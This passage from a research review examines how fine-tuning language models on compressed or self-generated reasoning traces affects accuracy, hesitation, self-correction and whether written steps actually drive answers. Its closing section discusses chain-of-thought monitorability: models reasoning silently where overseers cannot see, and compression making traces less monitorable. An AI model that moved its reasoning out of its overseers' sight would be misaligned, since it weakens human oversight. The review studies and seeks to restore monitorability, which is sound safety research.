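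Rewording the human solutions helped as well, raising Gemma-2-9B from 30% to 37% on MATH500. But it made the text only slightly more predictable to the model (perplexity fell from 4.00 to 3.87), so clearer wording may explain part of the improvement. None of these traces came from the students either. The experiment supports training on text that resembles the student's, which may be easier to obtain than the student's own short traces.

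This also suggests why deleting words works so badly. Much of the loss on TokenSkip's telegraphic traces comes from their strange grammar. An intact short trace sampled from the student starts with a low loss, so more of the update can come from the places where it differs from a typical attempt, such as a check it left out.

Yang and colleagues combine the two sources. Their student, Qwen3-1.7B, writes a trace, and Qwen3-8B rewrites it more concisely. At each position in the rewritten trace, the student then trains to match the larger model's probabilities for every possible next token, whereas ordinary SFT only raises the probability of the token that appears. No program checks the answers. The table shows how the student scores when a different model writes or compresses the training traces. Scores are the share of problems the student solved at least once in four attempts, averaged over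 five benchmarks.

| Who writes the trace | Who compresses it | Score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | | 68.2% | 8,200 |
| Teacher | Teacher | 69.8% | 9,900 |
| Student | Student | 70.5% | 7,900 |
| Student | Teacher | 71.3% | 6,100 |

When the same teacher compressed the traces, students wrote 38% less if the original traces were their own. This effect on length is more convincing than the effect on scores, because the scores differ by only 1.5 points and allowing four attempts can hide a loss of reliability.

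Two of the five benchmarks test subjects other than mathematics. After 200 updates on mathematics alone, the student's responses to questions about code shrank from 3,600 tokens to 2,300, and its score rose from 81.2% to 82.8%. On questions about long documents, responses shrank from 900 tokens to 700, and the score rose from 48.7% to 50.3%. The student's responses became only about a quarter shorter, compared with the teacher's 93% cuts, so it didn't copy the length of its training traces.

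### Correct traces written with the solution in view

A student model can generate traces that it could not have written without help. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) had the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model write two sets of 800 correct responses, one with only the question in the prompt and the other with a full correct solution as well. They then fine-tuned the same model on each set.

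| Training traces | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 37.9% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| Written unaided, about 12,000 tokens | 51.0% | 40.0% | 87.7% | 90.9% |
| Written with the solution, about 2,000 tokens | 20.2% | 12.7% | 57.0% | 65.5% |

The two training sets had the same author and number of examples, contained only correct answers, and were used with the same objective, but training on the second lowered the model's AIME24 score by 35 points. Brevity alone is unlikely to explain this, because Zhao and colleagues trained the same model on traces of at most 3,500 tokens and it lost 1.4 points on AIME24. Their training differed in other ways, including the use of fresh samples, so the comparison is only suggestive. A cleaner test would repeat Kim and colleagues' design with unaided traces of about 2,000 tokens.

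The most plausible cause is hindsight, as with rewritten traces and final summaries. The model learns to imitate a copy of itself that can see the solution, so training rewards it for committing to an approach just as confidently when it can't. On 100 problems that were hard for the model, unaided responses contained an average of 182 words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "check", while responses written with the solution contained 9. When Kim and colleagues penalised these words during reinforcement learning, responses became shorter and scores fell, though by less than when the model imitated the copy.

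On-policy SFT also reduces hesitation. Zhao and colleagues compared the next-token predictions of the original and trained models on the same traces, and found the largest differences at words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm". But their filter kept only attempts in which the model had reached the correct answer without help, so hesitating less had done no harm in those attempts. A model that already has the solution can hesitate less without risking a wrong answer.

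The teacher in mixed-policy distillation also has the full original trace when it rewrites it, but it computes the target probabilities from only the question and the rewritten trace so far. If the rewrite includes a step that nothing before it justifies, the teacher will probably give that step a low probability, and the student learns to do the same.

Narrow tests can hide the problem. Kim and colleagues note that self-distillation with access to solutions had worked well in chemistry, where the dataset has only six main types of question. On mathematics, with 128 or fewer training problems, it quickly reached high training scores and shortened responses by up to a factor of eight. But accuracy on AIME24 and MATH500 fell, and it fell further when the model had trained on fewer problems.

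### A short mode the model already had

The good results don't necessarily mean that the model learned anything about reasoning, because it could already produce every trace in these datasets. Perhaps training only makes the model favour a concise way of reasoning it already had, which would be neither copying a style nor gaining a skill. Munkhbat and colleagues liken their results to the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model gets its abilities from pretraining and that fine-tuning mostly determines how it presents them.

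There is good evidence that reasoning models have a short mode. *ConPress* (2026) reports that they write a shorter trace for each question when one prompt contains several questions, even though nothing in the prompt asks for brevity. Fine-tuning on those traces cuts token use by 30–60% on single questions.

Simply asking for brevity also shortens the responses of many models. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Starts, Better Ends*, asked Qwen3-8B to be concise, and its responses on MATH500 shrank from 3,099 tokens to 2,045 while its accuracy rose from 86.2% to 89.2%. They then trained the model on its correct concise responses, with the request removed from the prompt, so that brevity became the default. In a second stage, the model wrote its own responses and learned to match a copy of itself that still had the request in its prompt. This cut the length to 1,115 tokens and raised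 accuracy to 92.0%. Much of the gain in accuracy probably comes from the cap of 8,192 tokens, which the concise model reached less often.

In *S3-CoT*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave a model the same questions with requests for long and short reasoning, and averaged the differences between its internal activations to get a direction. Shifting the activations along this direction while the model writes shortens its traces, but shifting them too far makes it repeat itself endlessly. They collected traces of various lengths from school problems, kept the correct ones, and trained the model on slightly shortened traces first and much shorter ones later.

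The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model then wrote 16% less on four mathematics tests, and its accuracy went from 81.9% to 81.3%. On three sets of medical questions it wrote 20% less, with accuracy almost unchanged at about 35.5%. The cap was 65,536 tokens, so unfinished answers explain little of these results, which don't show the accuracy gains that Dong and colleagues saw. Qwen2.5-7B, which isn't a reasoning model, improved from 41.2% to 49.8% on the medical questions. But just asking it to be brief raised its accuracy to 47.1%, and another SFT method that made its responses longer raised it to 52.1%, so the shorter reasoning probably didn't cause the improvement.

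Du and colleagues also found that training a model only on its own shortest traces lowered accuracy considerably, so short traces can be a poor default even for a model that can produce them.

Zhao and colleagues report further evidence for selection. They measured the share of problems a model solved in at least one of many attempts. Training raised this share from 73.5% to 73.6% for the smaller model and from 84.6% to 85.7% for the larger one, so it hardly changed how many problems the models could solve.

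On-policy SFT shortened output on competition problems much more than prompting did. Asking the larger model to use at most five words per step cut its output by 64% on school problems but only 4% on AIME24, while on-policy SFT cut both by about two thirds. If the model could already write concisely on competition problems, this prompt didn't make it do so.

Repeated selection can also produce traces that the original model would almost never write. Suppose the model usually makes four needless checks in a solution, and skips each one independently with a probability of 10%. It skips all four in one attempt out of 10,000, so choosing the shortest of 16 samples will rarely find such a trace. If a few rounds of training raise each probability to 50%, it skips all four in one attempt out of 16. The model has learned no new operation, but if the checks are needless on some problems and essential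 on others, it can learn which ones to skip from the filter for correct answers, and selection would then improve its decision policy.

To test how far training goes beyond selection, researchers could sample the original model thousands of times per problem under the trained model's length limit. If it never solves certain problems that the trained model often solves within that limit, selecting whole traces can't be the explanation. They could also use the original model to score each step of the trained model's short traces. Steps that the original would hardly ever choose would suggest that training added something new, while a series of plausible steps would fit the example of the four checks. Zhao and colleagues made the opposite comparison, using the original model's traces, and found that the models differed mostly in whether to hesitate. That favours selection, but their only illustrations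 are a word cloud and two school problems.

Neither experiment would test whether the model checks its work when it needs to. To test that, researchers could plant a mistake halfway through a trace and have the original and fine-tuned models continue from there. If the fine-tuned model had learned when to check, it would repair the mistake about as often as the original, while making fewer checks on traces with no mistake. If it had only switched to a short mode, it would repair fewer mistakes by default but match the original when prompted to reason carefully. If that prompt made no difference, the training would have damaged its ability to repair mistakes.

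## Tests of whether the written steps do any work

A model can write a short, sensible trace and give the right answer without having used the trace to find it. It may have settled on the answer before it started writing, or done the calculation without writing it down. Accuracy doesn't show whether the model used the trace, so some researchers damage the traces before training, delete steps, or cut the traces off partway and ask for the answer. Others count how often a model corrects itself. Nearly all of these studies use uncompressed traces, so most of their results apply to compressed traces only by analogy.

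### Damaging the training traces

Yu and colleagues' survey mentions an early experiment, *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), in which disrupting the structure of the training traces hurt student models more than corrupting the traces' content. Structure means how the steps follow from one another, and content means the particular numbers and claims. Most compressors keep the numbers and the answer correct but change the structure, which on this evidence is more harmful.

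Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor’s New Reasoning*, ran a very small version of this test. (This Yang group is not the one behind mixed-policy distillation.) They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, on only ten worked solutions per benchmark, going through them 20 times. The solutions came from the instruction-tuned version of the same model, and nobody had compressed them. The researchers then damaged the solutions in several ways and trained a fresh copy of the model on each version:

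| Ten training examples | MATH500 | GSM8K | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.2% | 59.4% | 37.8% |
| Correct solutions | 81.2% | 84.2% | 64.0% |
| Solutions with wrong answers | 79.2% | 88.2% | 62.6% |
| Solutions with shuffled steps | 69.8% | 83.6% | 52.4% |
| Solutions with garbled text | 64.4% | 80.1% | 51.6% |
| Reasoning that doesn't match the answer | 48.4% | 67.6% | 46.7% |
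| Answers only | 16.8% | 2.6% | 8.3% |

Ten examples can't teach much mathematics, and putting wrong answers in them lowered the score by only 1.5 points. Yang, Huang and colleagues conclude that the model mostly learned the format of a step-by-step solution. That seems right for this model, which evidently had a lot of ability it didn't use by default. Training on the same ten solutions raised DeepSeek-Math-7B's average on six tests only from 9.9% to 10.2%. Qwen2.5-Math-72B stayed at 59.2%, probably because it already worked in steps.

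The researchers also claim that the order of the steps matters more than their correctness, and that the model can learn from almost anything with an intact format. The table fits this claim less well, because reasoning that doesn't match its answer keeps the format intact but did more damage than shuffling the steps. Perhaps students partly learn whether to use their own steps. A wrong solution still leads to the answer it gives, whereas a mismatched one teaches the student to write out reasoning and then ignore it. I am cautious about this explanation because the ranking reverses on a set of college problems (45.1% for mismatched reasoning and 21.8% for shuffled steps), and the researchers report repeat runs only for the correct solutions.

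The answers-only row is the extreme case of compression. After ten examples with no working, the model's score on school problems fell from 59.4% to 2.6%. The model can hardly have lost the ability to do school arithmetic. Ten examples were apparently enough to teach it to answer straight away, which kept it from using that ability.

These results also suggest why structure is more than style. Each token a model writes becomes input for the next one, so the layout of a trace changes the calculation. A student that learns to do one operation per line can use each intermediate result in later steps, whereas copying a teacher's favourite opening phrase doesn't help it calculate. But structure isn't enough for sound reasoning, because it doesn't determine which operation to do next. The ability to choose that operation has to come from the pretrained model, and DeepSeek-Math-7B apparently didn't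 have enough of it. Similarly, writing "let me check" gives a model the chance to find a mistake but not the ability to recognise one, as Ren and colleagues' smallest student showed.

More data didn't help. The model averaged 65.3% on four tests when trained on ten examples from each subset of the training data, and 64.2% with 2,500. Yang, Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the gains from learning a format soon level off. But the teacher scored only 66.8%, so the student had little left to learn from it. Training on ten long traces from DeepSeek-R1 lowered the model's score on six tests from 34.5% to 31.2%. Ren and colleagues saw a similar early dip with long traces, which faded with more training.

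Altering the test questions is another way to look for imitation. Yang, Huang and colleagues cite work in which substantial changes to familiar problems lowered the accuracy of o1-mini by 16.5% and of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking by 12.9%. They didn't give altered questions to their own student models, and neither o1-mini nor Gemini is known for training on compressed traces. To test compression, it would be useful to give the same altered problems to students trained on full traces and students trained on compressed ones, and measure which group loses more accuracy.

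### Deleting steps and dropping whole traces

Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing compression in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*. They collected correct traces from DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b for the same 500,000 or so mathematics problems and trained four student models on each set. In all four comparisons, the students trained on gpt-oss traces scored higher, by an average of 4.8 to 21.0 points across five mathematics tests. Longer training and a higher token cap didn't close the gap.

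To find out why, the researchers had another model label each step as proposing a new approach, deducing, verifying or backtracking. Proposals made up 33.3% of the steps in the R1 traces and 22.5% in the gpt-oss traces. R1 followed one proposal immediately with another 53% of the time, compared with 34% for gpt-oss. R1 often dropped an approach before working it out, and the models fine-tuned on its traces learned to do the same.

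The researchers then randomly deleted 10% of the steps from every trace and retrained the students. Students trained on gpt-oss traces lost a good deal of accuracy, while those trained on R1 traces lost very little and improved on a few tests. Random deletion is a crude form of compression because it doesn't try to find the dispensable steps, but the results show that the same cut can reduce accuracy much more with one set of traces than with another.

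The distillation results of Griot and colleagues fit this. Their rewriting models cut the gpt-oss traces less heavily than the longer Qwen traces, but under full fine-tuning, rewriting the gpt-oss traces lowered students' accuracy more than rewriting the Qwen traces in seven of eight comparisons, and by the same amount in the eighth. A compression ratio therefore means little unless we know how much of the original traces was redundant. A developer could estimate this by deleting a few steps at random and retraining a small student before choosing a ratio.

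Li, Xi and colleagues also dropped whole traces from the R1 set, keeping the number of training updates the same. They used three filters, each of which removed 20% of the traces. One removed traces with many more steps than the gpt-oss trace for the same problem. Another removed those with the highest share of steps containing words like "perhaps" and "alternatively". The last simply removed the longest. The table gives averages over the five tests:

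| Training traces | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B, higher cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All R1 traces | 57.4% | 49.5% | 54.9% |
| Without those far longer than gpt-oss's | 58.4% | 49.7% | 56.4% |
| Without those that branch most | 59.4% | 51.2% | 58.0% |
| Without the longest | 54.5% | 44.4% | 48.4% |

Dropping the traces that branched most helped all three, but dropping the longest hurt them. The longest traces probably belong to the hardest problems, so the length filter removes hard problems as well as wordy solutions. Comparing two solutions to the same problem avoids this. The result is therefore a reason to choose a short trace for each question, as Munkhbat and colleagues do, rather than apply one length limit to a whole dataset.

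Qwen3-8B averaged 59.6% after training on the half of the traces that branched least, and 56.2% after training on the half that branched most. Counting words like "perhaps" measures branching only roughly, but a control group makes the result more convincing. The tests are all mathematics, so they don't show whether the benefit of less branching carries over to other subjects.

This finding is compatible with the evidence that students need to see a search, such as the poor results from training on final summaries, because the filtered traces still contain plenty of search, and more than a fifth of gpt-oss's steps propose something new. The harm seems to come from abandoning ideas before testing them. A compressor that removes every failed attempt would remove these untested ideas, but also the serious attempts that a student could learn from.

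Training loss can also be misleading. Students trained on the R1 traces had a loss of roughly 0.2 to 0.3 per token, compared with about 0.6 for those trained on the gpt-oss traces, but still did worse. Li, Xi and colleagues found that the R1 traces contain more routine tokens, such as the digits of a simple sum, which are easy to predict and lower the average loss. Compression often removes such tokens, so a student could show a higher loss on compressed traces than on wordy ones without having learned any less.

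### Counting self-corrections

Measuring whether a model still checks its work is harder, because a trace can include phrases that suggest checking when the model hasn't checked anything. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* reports one of the more careful counts. The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on physics problems, either by reinforcement learning or by SFT on full traces from Qwen3-30B-A3B. They then searched 8,000 traces per model for 13 patterns of explicit correction, such as "Wait, no" and "I made a mistake", leaving out vaguer words like "Hmm".

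| Model | Tokens per trace | Corrections per trace | Corrections when right | Corrections when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7,148 | 24.2 | 12.9 | 31.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7,136 | 23.9 | 20.6 | 27.7 |
| SFT | 8,361 | 14.4 | 10.4 | 19.9 |

SFT halved the number of corrections per 1,000 tokens, from about 3.4 to 1.7. The researchers think the student copied the length of its teacher's traces without reasoning more deeply.

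Under reinforcement learning, backtracking shifted towards problems the model could solve, but part of this shift may come from which problems each model solved. The original model solved 39.4% of the problems and the reinforcement learning model 54.1%, so the second model's correct attempts probably include harder problems, which need more corrections whichever model solves them. The same effect would tend to raise the SFT model's corrections on the problems it solved, since it solved 58.4%, but it corrected itself less on those problems.

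Fewer corrections clearly did no harm on problems like those in training. But on problems adapted from research papers, SFT raised accuracy by only 0.4 points, while reinforcement learning raised it by 5.9. The SFT student may have lost some of its ability to recover on unfamiliar problems, which could explain the gap, but the two methods differ in too many ways to be sure. The student may also have learned to correct itself in Qwen's words, which the search patterns might miss.

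The same experiments also trained the student on traces from a concise teacher, gpt-oss-120B, which were much shorter than the student's own and contained little reflection. The student then scored 50.4% on familiar problems, compared with 58.4% after training on the Qwen3-30B-A3B traces. Training on traces from a larger Qwen model, which were longer than the student's, gave an even lower score of 47.3%. Qwen3-30B-A3B was the best teacher and its traces most resembled the student's, although it was the weakest of the three at solving the problems.

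Li, Xi and colleagues, by contrast, found that gpt-oss was the better teacher for every student. The physics student was already a reasoning model that reasoned at length, and it was trained on far fewer traces than their students. A concise style may be easier to teach to a model with no established way of reasoning, or replacing an established style may just take more examples.

### Cutting traces off and reading them alone

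A more direct approach is to test whether the answer depends on the trace. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, use two measures for this. (They are a third Yu group.)

For causal importance of reasoning (CIR), they cut a trace off after each token and make the model answer at once. If the trace matters, the model should become confident in its final answer only towards the end. Write *p*ₖ for the probability of that answer after *k* tokens and *p*_T for its probability after the whole trace of *T* tokens. The measure is

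$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has just two outcomes, the final answer or anything else. Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 10% for the first 800 tokens of a 1,000-token trace and 90% after that. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0.53 for the first 800 tokens and zero for the rest, so CIR is 0.42. If the probability is 90% from the start, CIR is zero and the trace contributed nothing.

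Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) tests whether a reader can work out the answer from the trace alone. The researchers delete the answer wherever it appears in the trace and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the model gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. In the example of Leo's age, a reader can still work out the answer from the compressed trace "2 × (26 − 5) = 42" after the 42 is deleted, but a trace that is only "42" would be left empty. SR is lenient, since a trace can pass without containing every necessary step.

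A trace can score high on one measure and low on the other. A heavily merged trace might have high CIR, because the model relies on every line, but low SR, because nobody else can follow the jumps between steps. A tidy explanation written after the model has settled on its answer would have low CIR and high SR.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues first applied RLVR alone to Qwen2.5-3B on 40 reasoning tasks. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17, and both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer directly scored about 5 points higher on average than one trained to reason first. Reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers therefore doesn't ensure that the written steps contribute to the answer, so a model trained this way may produce short traces and high scores without relying on those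 steps.

They then took eight tasks on which both measures had been close to zero, such as rotating a matrix or solving a small Sudoku. Before RLVR, they fine-tuned the model on a few traces from o3-mini, which had instructions to explain each step as if to a student. The SFT loss covered the traces but not the final answers. These are approximate values at the end of the RLVR stage:

| Traces used for SFT | CIR | SR |
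|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without SFT and reached roughly 50–63% with the larger SFT sets. On the matrix tasks, the model had previously restated the instructions in general terms, but now wrote out the matrix after each operation.

This is good evidence that SFT can teach a model to write steps that it then uses, and that it needs surprisingly few examples. It doesn't isolate the effect of SFT, because every value was measured after reinforcement learning. The traces also spelled out each intermediate result, so they were the opposite of compressed. An obvious next experiment is to repeat the 64-trace condition with the intermediate matrices removed. If CIR and SR stayed high, the model would have learned to work in steps from traces that hid some of them. If they fell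 back towards zero, the model would have needed the spelled-out results to learn this.

Shortening a trace can raise CIR automatically, which could mislead anyone who runs that experiment. Suppose a model settles on its answer after 800 tokens, then spends another 1,200 confirming it, and CIR is 0.21. Removing the last 1,000 tokens doubles CIR to 0.42, although the model uses its first 800 tokens exactly as before. Lorup found that more than half of a model's thinking tokens can come after its answer has settled, which suggests that this would happen often. A fairer comparison would add up the divergence over the trace without dividing by its length, or include only the tokens before the answer settles.

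### Steps the model never writes

If a student skips the 21 in Leo's problem and still writes 42, it may have calculated the 21 silently, or it may have used a shortcut that doesn't need it. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) supports the second explanation. Repeated training harmed the implicit students of Matsutani and colleagues, which also suggests that they relied on memorised patterns. But how much a model can do silently depends a great deal on the model.

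OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines what makes models better at reasoning without a written trace. Base models with lower perplexity, meaning they predict text better, can do more of this reasoning, and some architectural changes also help. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), by the LessWrong author draganover, collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. Both works imply that a stronger model may be able to safely leave out a step that a small model has to write, though neither is about training on compressed traces.

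This fits the TokenSkip results, in which larger models lost less accuracy. Most experiments on compressed traces use students with fewer than 15 billion parameters, so they probably overstate how much accuracy the best current models would lose from the same compression on the same problems. On harder problems, even those models presumably can't do some steps without writing them out, and a student trained on short traces still has to distinguish those steps from the ones it can skip.

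To test for silent calculation, researchers could look for the missing 21 in the model's internal activations at the point where it writes 42. A model can represent a number without using it, so they would also need to replace the internal 21 with, say, 23 and see whether the answer changes to 46. If it did, the model would have calculated and used the 21 without writing it down. If the answer stayed at 42, the model must have reached it some other way, which might not work on a longer or less familiar problem.

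Silent calculation is a problem even when it is reliable, because people who monitor a model can't see it. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent, though it calls its measures imperfect proxies. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, study compression as one cause of the problem. Compressed traces had made one of their test models less monitorable. They trained it further, rewarding it when reading the trace makes its output easier to predict. The reward needs no labels or monitoring model.

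The training improved monitorability in this model and in two others that had lost it in different ways. In models with undamaged traces, it made the trace more relevant to the final answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues got a similar result when they added CIR or SR to the reward in RLVR. Raising one measure generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same.

Traces that compression has made uninformative can therefore be made informative again. Whether this helps a developer who wants short traces depends on how long they are after the repair. If they are still short, the model has learned to put more of its reasoning into fewer words. The training has undone the compression if the traces have grown back to their original length.
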